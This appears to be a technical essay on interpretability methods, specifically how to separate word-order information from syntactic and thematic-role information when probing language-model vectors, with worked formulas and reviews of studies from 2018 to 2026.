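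They also repeated the experiment with the same encoders after randomly shuffling the words of each sentence, which removes any tendency for one word to come before another. Accuracy with averaged vectors fell to chance, as expected if those tendencies were the only source of the 70%. The LSTM's accuracy fell only slightly, so its vectors contain the order of the words even when that order is not English. Skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences in a text, dropped from 81.1% to 76.5%. Some of this drop is expected even if the encoder represents word order equally well in shuffled text, because the classifier can no longer use the words' identities to help guess their order.

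The baseline for this task should therefore be the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the two words, which is 67%. Against this baseline, averaged vectors eliminate about 9% of the errors and the LSTM vectors eliminate about 73%. Against a baseline of 50%, averaged vectors would seem to eliminate 40% of the errors, which makes no sense because averaging discards word order.

The averaged vector is a slightly stricter baseline, because it includes the other words in the sentence but not their order. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) uses it to check its test sentences. If averaged vectors score above chance on a task meant to require word order, the choice of words must predict some of the answers.

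Ettinger and colleagues generated sentences from a small vocabulary in which any noun, such as "professor" or "student", could be the subject or object of any transitive verb. The classifier received a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicted whether the noun came before the verb. Averaged vectors now scored 55.0%, and four recurrent encoders scored between 86.4% and 93.2%. When the researchers replaced the sentence vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to chance, so the noun and verb alone did not predict the order. With baselines this low, nearly all of the encoders' above-chance accuracy must reflect the order of words in the particular sentence.

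Ettinger and colleagues then used the same sentence vectors to predict whether the noun was the agent of the verb. The sentences included passives and relative clauses, so word order alone was not enough. The four encoders scored between 50.1% and 63.7%. A small network can therefore easily read word order from a sentence vector but recover little or nothing about who did what.

Another way to deal with word identity is to leave the two words out of the input. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, object that including the word vectors contaminates a test of the sentence vector. They instead swapped two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, as in "What you are doing out there?", and trained a classifier to detect the swap from the sentence vector alone. Averaged word vectors scored 50.8%, and trained encoders between 54.5% and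 83.6%.

This removes the problem but changes what the test measures. To detect a swap, the classifier needs evidence that the order is unusual for English, and a vector could encode the exact word order without encoding that evidence. The test also has its own shortcut. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and neighbouring word pairs scored 63.8%, higher than several of the recurrent encoders.

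### A version for word vectors

Most syntactic probes use one vector per word, computed in context, rather than a sentence vector. These vectors can contain position themselves, so the classifier needs only the vectors of the two words, h_i and h_j, and can be linear:

score = w·(h_i − h_j)

A positive score means that word i came first. Swapping the words gives w·(h_j − h_i), the same score with the opposite sign, so the prediction always reverses. If the classifier orders "chef" and "onion" correctly, it also orders "onion" and "chef" correctly. Testing on flipped pairs therefore adds no information about accuracy, although including both orders in training keeps the labels balanced.

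In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) concatenated the two vectors instead, which gives a score of u·h_i + v·h_j + b. If the training data contain every pair in both orders, this reduces to the difference form. Replacing (u, v, b) with (−v, −u, −b) swaps the losses on each pair and its flipped copy, so the total loss stays the same. Because the loss is convex, the average of the two solutions is at least as good, and it has v = −u and b = 0.

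Because of its difference form, the classifier gives each word a single number, w·h, and sorts the sentence by that number. So it can't put "chef" before "chopped", "chopped" before "onion" and "onion" before "chef" all at once. Over all pairs in a sentence, its accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the sorted order and the true one. An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a τ of 0.7.

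Ravishankar and colleagues trained their classifier on the final layer of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, using up to 10,000 word pairs from English sentences of at most 30 tokens. Its accuracy was between 80% and 82%, but fell to between 50% and 53% on a version of the model trained without position vectors, so word identity helped it very little.

That is far below the 67% that Adi and colleagues got from word identity, probably because their classifier had a hidden layer and at least thirty times as many training examples, enough to learn where many individual words tend to appear. The floor depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the language, so researchers need to measure it again for each experiment. For word vectors, they can train the same classifier on the same pairs, using the model's input vectors before it adds any position signal. Pairs of identical words provide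 a further check. In "The chef chopped the onion", a classifier that ignores capital letters and uses only word identity gives "the" the same score both times, so its floor on that pair is exactly 50%.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, removed the words altogether. They trained the classifier on pairs of the position vectors that models add to their input:

| Position vectors | Pairs in the right order |
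|---|---|
| BERT | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% |
| GPT-2 | 98.4% |
| Sines and cosines | 94.9% |

These accuracies don't carry over to sentences, because Wang and Chen used 512 positions, and two random positions are about 170 apart on average, much farther than two words in a typical sentence. But the last row shows that the classifier can get the order wrong even when the vectors contain it. A linear regression recovered the position from the sine and cosine vectors with an average error of 0.0. The same linear map would put every pair in the right order, so the classifier's 5% of errors must come from how it learned, not from missing information.

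A linear probe can also recover order from newer models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave language models lists of 20 items and trained a linear probe to predict an item's place in the list, where chance is 5%. The probe's accuracy was about 95% for models with rotary encoding in every layer and about 83% for models with rotary encoding only in layers that attend to a short window of text.

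### How accuracy depends on distance

Two words that are far apart are easier to put in order than two neighbours. To see by how much, suppose that the classifier's number for the word at position i is its position times a constant a, plus random noise:

w·h_i = ai + ε_i

The noise ε_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and is independent for each word. (From here on, s is this standard deviation and no longer a sentence vector, and the sign of w is chosen so that a is positive and the larger number belongs to the later word.) The difference between the numbers for words i and j is

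w·(h_i − h_j) = a(i − j) + (ε_i − ε_j)

The variances of the two noise terms add up to 2s², so the noise in the difference has standard deviation s√2. The classifier is right if this noise doesn't reverse the sign of a(i − j), which happens with probability

accuracy = Φ(a|i − j| / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Only the ratio a/s matters, since multiplying w by a constant changes both equally.

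With a = 1 and s = 2, the noise in each number is typically about two positions. The expected accuracy is then:

| Pairs in the test | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring words | 64% |
| Two positions apart | 76% |
| Three positions apart | 86% |
| Five positions apart | 96% |
| Random pairs from 5-word sentences | 75% |
| Random pairs from 10-word sentences | 85% |
| Random pairs from 20-word sentences | 92% |

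All seven numbers describe the same representation. A researcher who tests only neighbouring words would report 64%, and one who samples random pairs from 20-word sentences would report 92%. Readers can therefore infer little from an accuracy about how much positional information the vectors contain unless they know which pairs were tested. The choice of pairs also matters when comparing the classifier with a syntactic probe. If the probe has to distinguish subjects from objects three positions apart, the relevant word-order accuracy in this example is 86%.

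The psychologist Louis Thurstone derived this formula in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, to describe how people compare pairs of things, such as weights or handwriting samples. He multiplied Φ⁻¹ of the proportion of correct comparisons by √2 to get the distance between two items in units of s. The same calculation can test the model above. If the classifier correctly orders words two positions apart 76% of the time, the distance is 1 unit, or half a unit per position. The distance for words five positions apart should then be 2.5 units, and if it isn't, the model's assumptions are wrong.

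Ravishankar and colleagues' results allow a rough check. They also trained a linear regression to predict a word's position from its RoBERTa vector, with an R² of 0.68. Under the model,

R² = a²V / (a²V + s²)

where V is the variance of the positions. For a 20-word sentence V is about 33, which makes s about four times a. The expected accuracy on random pairs is then about 83%, close to the 80% to 82% that they measured. On neighbouring words it would be only about 57%.

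The check fails for a RoBERTa trained on shuffled text. Its R² of 0.60 implies an accuracy of about 80%, but the classifier scored only 65% to 72%. It scored highest with the largest training set, so it may have needed more pairs.

The assumption of independent noise is probably wrong too. Suppose that the numbers for all the words in one sentence are too high by the same amount. This makes predictions of ordinal position worse but has no effect on the differences between words. Thurstone's general law allows for such shared errors. If the noise for two words has correlation r, the accuracy becomes

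Φ(a|i − j| / (s√(2(1 − r))))

With r = 0.5 in the example above, accuracy rises from 64% to 69% for neighbours and from 96% to 99% for words five apart. Accuracy therefore measures how well the vectors preserve relative order, and it can be high even where ordinal position is hard to recover.

The amount of noise may also vary along the sentence. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models retrieve an item from a list, such as who loves pie in a list of people and foods. They replaced the model's internal vector with one from another prompt and recorded which item the model then retrieved. The effect of position was precise at the beginning and end of a 20-item list but spread over several neighbouring items in the middle. If words in a sentence behave similarly, s√2 in the formula becomes √(s_i² + s_j²). With a = 1, the classifier would order neighbouring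 words correctly 76% of the time where s is 1, but only 59% where s is 3.

The constant a can also vary. In a left-to-right model with equal attention weights, the first token's share of the average falls from 1 to 1/2 between positions 1 and 2, but only from 1/9 to 1/10 between positions 9 and 10. A classifier that relied on this signal would order neighbouring words much more easily at the start of a sentence than later on. Researchers matching word pairs between a word-order test and a syntactic test should therefore match the words' positions in the sentence as well as the distance between them.

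### Classifying sentence patterns is a different task

Some studies use "word order" to mean the pattern of a whole sentence. For example, *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to distinguish subject–verb–object from verb–subject–object clauses in Greek. The classifier receives a summary of the model's activity over part of the sentence rather than a pair of words, and each sentence has one label.

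A change in word order can change the correct answer to one task but not the other. If English allowed "The chef chopped the onion" to be written as "Chopped the chef the onion", the pattern would change from subject–verb–object to verb–subject–object, but the pairwise answer for the two nouns would stay the same because "chef" still comes before "onion". A pattern classifier could distinguish the two sentences by detecting whether the clause starts with a noun or a verb, without any information about which noun came first. A perfect pairwise classifier could put all the words in order, but identifying the pattern would also require information about which noun is the subject.

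## What does a word-order control rule out, and what does it leave open?

A pairwise word-order classifier shows whether a model's vectors contain word order, but not whether a syntactic probe uses it. One way to find out is to train both on the same pairs of nouns, where one noun is the agent and the other the patient of the same verb, such as "chef" and "onion", and compare their scores. Both receive the two nouns' vectors from the same layer, in random order, and have the same form and the same split into training and test pairs. Only the labels differ, with the order classifier predicting which noun came first in the sentence and the syntactic probe predicting which is the agent.

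No published study of models or brains appears to make exactly this comparison, so the interpretation of its outcomes given here is original analysis. The closest match is the work of Ettinger and colleagues, who trained classifiers for order and for role on the same encoders' sentence vectors, with 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items per task:

| Sentence vector | Does the noun precede the verb? | Is the noun the verb's agent? |
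|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 55.0% | 51.3% |
| SDAE (trained to restore damaged sentences) | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-thought, reading forwards | 93.2% | 62.3% |
| Skip-thought, reading in both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% |
| InferSent (trained to judge whether one sentence implies another) | 86.4% | 50.1% |

Each task used different sentences, which could explain some of the gap between the columns. Brain researchers have separated the two properties through their choice of sentences. *Organization and Independence or Interdependence?* (2018), for example, describes an experiment with French phrases in two word orders.

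### The four outcomes

| Order accuracy | Syntactic accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | evidence against a relative-order shortcut |
| high | high | nothing about the shortcut, since vectors can contain both |
| high | low | order is available, but the probe can't get the structure from it |
| low | low | very little, since both classifiers may have failed for the same reason |

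Ettinger and colleagues' encoders had high order accuracy and low role accuracy. Current encoders would probably score high on both. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports linear probes that identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vectors of three recent encoders. All were nearly perfect except the object probe on ModernBERT. High scores on both tasks would be expected from a model that parsed every sentence and also tracked position, or from one that tracked only position, if its test sentences had ordinary word order.

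High syntactic accuracy with low order accuracy would be more informative, but it can hardly occur in ordinary English, where the agent usually comes first. Suppose the agent comes first in a fraction q of the pairs and the role probe has accuracy A. The role probe can also serve as an order classifier if we assume that the noun it labels as the agent comes first. It then gives the right order whenever its label is correct and the agent comes first, which is true of at least A + q − 1 of the pairs. With A = 0.96 and q = 0.95, that is 91%. If a separate order classifier of the same form scores only 60% on the same pairs, its training has failed.

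The informative outcome therefore requires sentences in which the agent often comes second. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) built a set in which each person is the agent in some sentences and the patient in others, and comes first or second equally often in each role. The sentences include passives, clefts ("It was the onion that the chef chopped"), relative clauses and datives. Linear probes on the full vectors of three current models, one Qwen and two Gemma, recovered the role almost perfectly, even for pairs of people absent from the probes' training data.

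In a set like this, relative order alone gives 50%. The role probe's accuracy therefore rules out relative order as its only source, whatever an order classifier scores. The order classifier is more useful when the sentences are only partly balanced. Suppose it is right on a share O of the pairs, and its errors are unrelated to whether the agent comes first. A role probe that used only this order signal would then have an accuracy of

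qO + (1 − q)(1 − O)

With q = 0.75 and O = 0.80, this is 65%. A rule that used the actual word order would score 75%, but the probe has to recover the order from the vectors, which it can do only imperfectly. A role probe that scored 72% would therefore need information besides relative order, even though it scored below the rule.

BERT's middle layers come close to combining low position accuracy with high syntactic accuracy. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained one classifier to identify the nth word of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9. It was nearly perfect on the first three layers of BERT-base, but from layer 4 its accuracy fell sharply as n grew. They trained another classifier to identify the main auxiliary verb, such as "will" in "the cat that can meow will sleep". It was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11, even though the main auxiliary was always the first auxiliary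 in the training sentences and never the first in the test sentences.

This differs slightly from the control described above because the two classifiers used different sentences and the nth-word task measures ordinal position, which can become hard to decode while relative order stays easy to decode.

### Why is overall accuracy uninformative?

Suppose that agents come first in 95% of the test sentences and that a role probe scores 96%. Always choosing the earlier noun scores 95%, so the probe seems to have gained almost nothing from structure. But this depends on how it does on the other 5%, the conflict sentences. If its accuracy is a on the ordinary sentences and c on the conflict sentences, then

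0.95a + 0.05c = 0.96

The value of c is lowest when the probe gets every ordinary sentence right (a = 1):

c ≥ (0.96 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.20

So the probe may be right on only 20% of the conflict sentences, or on all of them if its accuracy on the ordinary sentences is 95.8%. A probe that nearly always follows word order can get the same overall score as one that gets every exception right.

A higher overall score only slowly narrows the range of possible accuracy on the conflict sentences. A probe with 97.5% overall accuracy must get at least 50% of them right, which is chance when choosing between two nouns, and one with 99% must get at least 80% right. At 95% or below there is no guaranteed minimum, though a probe that scores 93% overall could still get every conflict sentence right.

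If the 96% is the probe's true accuracy, the vectors must contain some information about role besides relative order, because order alone can't exceed 95%. That information could be word meaning rather than structure. Meaning alone identifies the agent in most English sentences, so it could easily account for the extra percentage point. The extra point could also be due to chance. A test set of 1,000 sentences contains about 50 conflict sentences, and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 96% runs from about 94.8% to 97.2%, which includes 95%.

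### The information that remains once position is known

An ideal control would measure

I(H; Y | P)

where H is the representation, Y is the structural label and P is position. This is the amount by which H reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows P. If one can compute P from H, the total splits into two parts:

I(H; Y) = I(P; Y) + I(H; Y | P)

In the example, Y indicates which of two nouns is the agent and carries 1 bit of information. Knowing which noun came first provides 0.71 bits, so even a perfect parser could add only 0.29 bits.

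Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They compare a representation with a *control function*, which keeps only part of what the representation contains. They show that the difference between the two in information about Y equals the representation's information about Y conditional on the control function's output. Their control function kept only the identity of the word. They estimated that BERT's vectors had more information about parts of speech than word identity did in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about dependency labels. With a control function that keeps only position, the difference is I(H; Y | P).

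Pimentel and colleagues also found a problem with measuring information this way. If BERT never gives two different contexts the same vector, its vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. An untrained network would usually meet this condition too, so I(H; Y | P) would be the same for both networks. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore count only the information that a chosen type of probe, such as a linear one, can extract.

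They also argue that subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's is not the same as conditioning on the baseline. Suppose that the agent comes first in every active sentence and second in every passive, that 5% of the sentences are passive, and that a vector records only whether the sentence is passive. The rule that the first noun is the agent scores 95%. A role probe that sees only the vector can't tell which noun is which, so it scores 50%, 45 points lower. But a probe given both word order and the vector scores 100%. Subtraction makes the vector look worthless, although it contains all the information about role that order lacks.

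### Random labels test for memorisation, not position

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) build control tasks by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "chef" might be labeled a noun everywhere and "onion" a verb. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

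On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may come from its greater ability to fit labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes part of this interpretation. In its experiments, accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

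A control with random labels can detect a probe that has memorised words, but a probe that uses only word order passes it easily. Suppose the control randomly labels each noun as an agent or a patient and keeps that label wherever the noun occurs. A role probe that used only word order would score 95% on the real labels and about 50% on the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be about 45 percentage points, which is high.

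Researchers can adapt the method by shuffling labels within each position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict from a model's internal state whether the model will succeed on a question. The success rate varied with position, so a probe could do well using position alone. The shuffling kept each position's success rate but broke the connection between labels and individual questions. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

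*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar control that shuffles labels between sequences but keeps each label at its position. For strings of nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, the same as guessing from position, while the real probes scored 100%. A researcher could apply this control to grammatical roles by shuffling "subject" and "object" among nouns at the same place in their sentences. A probe that used only ordinal position would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

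### What does a failed order classifier leave open?

If the order classifier fails, order may still be in the vectors. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative probing result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the chosen place in the model. Zacharopoulos and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier for Greek clause patterns on layers 20 to 31 and applied it to earlier layers, where it labelled 99.3% of verb–subject–object clauses as subject–verb–object and scored 49.3% overall, about chance. Classifiers trained on the early layers did better than chance, so the pattern was present in both sets of layers but in different forms.

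Even when the classifier is trained and tested on the same layer, low accuracy on relative order leaves several possibilities open:

- The vectors may contain ordinal position for only some words. Suppose they mark the second word of each sentence and nothing else. An order classifier would score about 54% on random pairs from a 20-word sentence, but a probe that receives one noun at a time could use the mark to find subjects like "chef" in "The chef chopped the onion".
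- They may contain linear distance without direction. If position ran one way along an axis in half the sentences and the other way in the rest, an order classifier would score 50%, but the distance between two words along the axis would still match their linear distance.
- They may contain sentence length. This is the same for both words, so it cancels when the order classifier subtracts one vector from the other. "The chef chopped the onion" has five words and its passive has seven, so in sentences generated from templates, length can reveal which ones are passive.
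- Order may have a nonlinear form. A nonlinear syntactic probe could then use information that a linear order classifier misses. Dawlah and colleagues checked for a similar problem with roles by adding two kinds of nonlinear probe to their linear one.
- The classifier may have had too little training data, as perhaps with the RoBERTa trained on shuffled text.

Training the order classifier on the same noun pairs as the role probe closes some of these gaps. For example, if the vectors mark only the second word of the sentence, and that word is usually the agent, the classifier will do well on those pairs even though it fails on random ones.

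### The control has to match the probe

Relative order is the natural shortcut for a probe that compares two nouns, but other probes have other shortcuts:

| What the probe uses | Likely shortcut | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| one word's vector | ordinal position | shuffle labels within each position |
| two vectors, to choose between the words | relative order | pairwise word-order classifier |
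| the squared distance between two vectors | linear distance | the same probe, trained on linear distance |

A structural probe doesn't use relative order, because its distance from word i to word j equals its distance from j to i. Reversing the words in "The chef chopped the onion" flips the relative order of every pair but leaves every linear distance the same. So a classifier's failure to predict relative order isn't evidence that the probe found the tree without using linear distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues' baseline has the right form, but it takes distances directly from the sentence, so it doesn't show how well a probe can recover them from the vectors.

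In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček ran the matching control by training one kind of structural probe on BERT-large to predict different distances. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.842 for syntactic distance and 0.979 for linear distance, but only 0.220 for distances in randomly generated trees, even on the training sentences. The low score on random trees makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the other two scores. This is another case of high scores for both syntactic and linear distance, and BERT's vectors contain linear distance even more clearly.

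Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained the probes jointly, to see which dimensions of the vector space each one uses. At layer 16, the probe for syntactic distance used 126 dimensions and the probe for linear distance used 70, with 23 in common. They suggest that the overlap arises because one can often infer dependency links from relative positions. But the probe for random trees used 262 dimensions and shared 50 of them with linear distance. Choosing each probe's dimensions at random from the 1,024 available would give expected overlaps of about 9 and 18. Both actual overlaps are nearly three times as large, so the overlap with position is not specific to syntax.

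A matched control can also show that an apparent link between probe scores and grammatical performance is not specific to syntax. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, a non-syntactic control probe's scores predicted how well models handled irregular word forms with an adjusted R² of 0.30, higher than the syntactic probes achieved for most grammatical phenomena.

### A control with reordered sentences

An August 2026 study of ambiguous words used sentence pairs instead of a classifier. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how differently a model represents a word in two contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. To check whether position or grammatical role could explain the differences, they also compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat"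 in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median cosine distances (0 means that two vectors point in the same direction) for the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Layers | Two meanings of one word | Same word in reordered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 |

The distance was larger for ambiguous words at every layer, and Scott and colleagues conclude that changes in sequence order can't explain the separation. That seems right for reorderings like these, but the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the two "bank" sentences have few words in common. Some of the difference could therefore come from the neighbouring words rather than the meaning of "bank". Comparing a word with a single meaning in two unrelated sentences would test this.

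In the reordered pairs, moving "cat" from second to fifth place also changes it from subject to object, so the distances of 0.113 to 0.223 combine the effects of position and role. The available context also changes, because Llama processes text from left to right. Its vector for "cat" can reflect only "The cat" when the word is second, but the whole sentence when it is fifth.

In a left-to-right model, using a passive to hold a noun's position fixed wouldn't help. "The cat chased the mouse" and "The cat was chased by the mouse" begin with the same two words, so the vector for "cat" is identical in both, even though its thematic role differs. To compare roles at a fixed position, researchers need sentences that make the role clear before the noun appears, or they have to use the vector of a later word.

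### Isn't word order part of syntax?

English marks grammatical roles largely through word order. A linguist could therefore object that a model representing word order already represents much of English syntax, so controlling for order removes part of what the probe is supposed to find.

The objection is right that I(H; Y | P) excludes any information about structure that position also provides. In a language where the agent always came first, this quantity would be zero for every model, even one that parsed each sentence perfectly. A low value therefore means that position would explain the probe's success equally well, but it is not evidence that the model lacks syntax.

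A model can represent word order without having the rule that turns order into roles. The rule "the earlier noun is the agent" uses only position. The grammatical rule also uses the verb's form and words such as "by" and "that", so it correctly identifies "chef" as the agent in "The onion was chopped by the chef". The two rules give different answers only on exceptions like this one, so these sentences are needed to tell the rules apart, even though they are rare. Ettinger and colleagues' results show that order can be easy to read from a vector when roles are not.

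Some evidence suggests that BERT does more than track which noun comes earlier. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) reports that a probe's predictions for the same words differed depending on whether they were in subject or object position. To test whether a word's approximate position could explain this, the experimenters scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. The approximate order that remained was not enough to override the words' usual roles. The test is imperfect because two such moves can reverse the order of "chef" and "onion" in a five-word sentence, and scrambling makes the text ungrammatical.

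A model may also handle one kind of exception and fail on another. Lin and colleagues trained a probe to find the subject noun in sentences where it was always the first noun. On BERT-base, the probe was nearly perfect in the later layers when tested on phrases such as "the queen bee can sting", but it did poorly on "the queen's bee can sting". The subject noun is "bee" in both. They suspect that BERT treats "'s" as a short form of "is", which would make "queen" look like the subject. Success on a single construction can therefore come from a local cue. A role probe that combined word order with the presence of "by" would handle simple passives and still fail on "It was the onion that the chef chopped".

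## What happens when test sentences pull word order and structure apart?

A probe that uses word order and a probe that uses structure give the same answers on ordinary sentences. Researchers have built several kinds of test sentences to distinguish the two, but most kinds still allow some shortcut.

| Design | Example | What stays the same | What order can still predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped nouns | The onion chopped the chef | the words and the sentence pattern | grammatical and thematic role |
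| Passive | The onion was chopped by the chef | who did what | grammatical role |
| Object-first clause | It was the onion that the chef chopped | who did what, and the grammatical roles | neither role, if half the sentences are ordinary |
| Free word order with case marking | Greek clauses with the verb before or after its subject | the words and the roles | depends on the label |
| Ambiguous sentence | The chef hit the waiter with the spoon | the words and their order | neither structure |

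In the passive, "onion" comes first and is also the grammatical subject. A mix of actives and passives can therefore test whether an agent probe uses word order, but a subject probe could get every sentence right by choosing the first noun. To test a subject probe, researchers need both clauses in which the object comes first and ordinary clauses. If the object came first in every clause, the probe could always find the subject by choosing the later noun.

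It also matters whether the probe is trained on conflict sentences. Lin and colleagues used them only for testing. A probe that had learned the positional rule would then fail, so a high score is strong evidence that it didn't learn the rule. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the positional rule even though the vectors also contain the structure. The errors can help show which rule a probe learned. When the probes missed the main auxiliary verb, they almost always chose the first auxiliary instead, as the positional rule predicts. On phrases like "the queen bee", the probe for BERT-large did worse than chance, but it chose the object of the sentence rather than "queen", so the first-noun rule doesn't explain that failure.

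### Swapped nouns

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022), Isabel Papadimitriou, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald tested whether probes for grammatical role depend on word meaning. They trained small neural networks as probes to tell subjects from objects, using the vectors of 864 subjects and 864 objects from annotated text. They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2, and one on the models' fixed word vectors, which don't encode word position.

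They used the fixed-vector probe to sort the test nouns. A noun is *prototypical* if this probe predicts its actual role from the word alone, as it might when "chef" is a subject, and non-prototypical if it predicts the opposite role. Accuracy on prototypical nouns was high at every layer. On non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers tended to predict the word's usual role, and accuracy was high only after the middle layers. Results for GPT-2 were much like those for BERT. Most nouns in natural text are prototypical, so average accuracy over all nouns is high at every layer and hides the improvement on non-prototypical nouns.

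The sorting guarantees that the fixed-vector probe gets every non-prototypical noun wrong, so some of the improvement in the first few layers may come from using a different probe. This can't explain the high accuracy in the later layers.

The other words in a sentence might also suggest a noun's role, whatever their order. To rule this out, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald swapped the subject and object of naturally occurring clauses, turning "A girl raises her hand" into "A hand raises her girl". They swapped only nouns that matched in number, so that the verb would agree with either. In the later layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy, labelling "hand" an object in the original and a subject after the swap.

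So word meaning and word choice don't explain the result, but position still could. The swap moves "hand" from after the verb to before it, and the rule "a noun before the verb is a subject" gets both versions right. For GPT-2, position is almost the only possible explanation, because the model reads left to right and its vector for "hand" in the swapped sentence reflects only the words "A hand". The probe can recognise "hand" as a subject there only because no verb has come yet.

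One experiment tested whether rough word position was enough by scrambling sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences were close to chance on non-prototypical nouns.

This is good evidence against the rule "the earlier noun is the subject" but weak evidence against the rule "a noun before the verb is a subject". "The chef chopped the onion" has 31 orders in which no word is more than two places from where it started. "Chef" still comes before "onion" in 28 of them, and two nouns that start four or more places apart can never trade order, so the scrambling mostly preserves which noun is earlier. But "chopped" comes before "chef" in 12 of the 31, so the scrambling often destroys the order of the subject and its verb. If the original probes had used the second rule, one would still expect the probes on scrambled text to fail.

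### What has later work added?

BERT-base and GPT-2 are small, old models, and swapping nouns doesn't separate their roles from their positions. Dawlah and colleagues separated the two with a balanced test set, and their probes still recovered the agent almost perfectly from current models.

Other recent work edits the vectors to see whether the model's behaviour changes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the vectors of seven language models with an equation that pairs each word with a role:

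E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is a vector for the word, r_i is a vector for its role, such as "subject", and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size. To test the approximation, they replaced the model's own vector with E, and the output mostly stayed the same. The equation also worked for combinations absent from the training sentences, such as "scientist" as a subject.

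Replacing one term in the equation's sum moves a word from one role to another. After McCoy and colleagues changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from subject adjective to object adjective, the model behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The model therefore uses the information that the edit changed, which a probe's accuracy can't show.

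But the edit moves "clever" from before the verb to after it, so it has the same confound as swapped nouns. The researchers also choose the roles themselves. In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so the labels "subject" and "second word" fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues note that a good fit doesn't identify the roles a network uses, because a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, for instance, roles based on position from both ends of the list fitted almost perfectly, but roles based only on position from the right-hand end did nearly as well.

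### Who did what to whom?

In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) used passives and clefts to test whether sentence vectors encode thematic roles. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the eight-billion-parameter Persimmon. All four were trained only to predict words, except that BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence follows another. They took BERT's sentence vector from a marker at the start of the input and the other models' sentence vectors from the final full stop.

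Their first experiment started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with a swapped version, "The author saved the lawyer". The passive keeps the roles and changes the syntax, while the swap does the opposite. In all four models, the swapped version's vector was more similar to the original's than the passive's was. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive more similar.

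But the passive adds "was" and "by", while the swapped version has the same words as the original. A model could represent the roles perfectly and still give this result, because the overall similarity of two vectors also depends on everything else they contain. Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with more varied sentences and a classifier that could pick out the relevant part of the vector.

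They wrote 1,200 sentences about someone giving something to someone else, using 12 structures. Examples are "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". The classifier received the difference between two sentence vectors, with minus signs removed, and predicted whether the sentences had the same agent and patient or had them swapped. They counted the recipient as a kind of patient. They trained the classifier on ten structures, tested it on the other two and repeated this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

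Many of the classifiers did better than chance, but most scored below 60%. The best classifier, on layer 5 of GPT-2, had a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 64% to 74%. Its accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% depending on the test structures, and it was at or below chance for 36% of the pairs. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with opposite roles.

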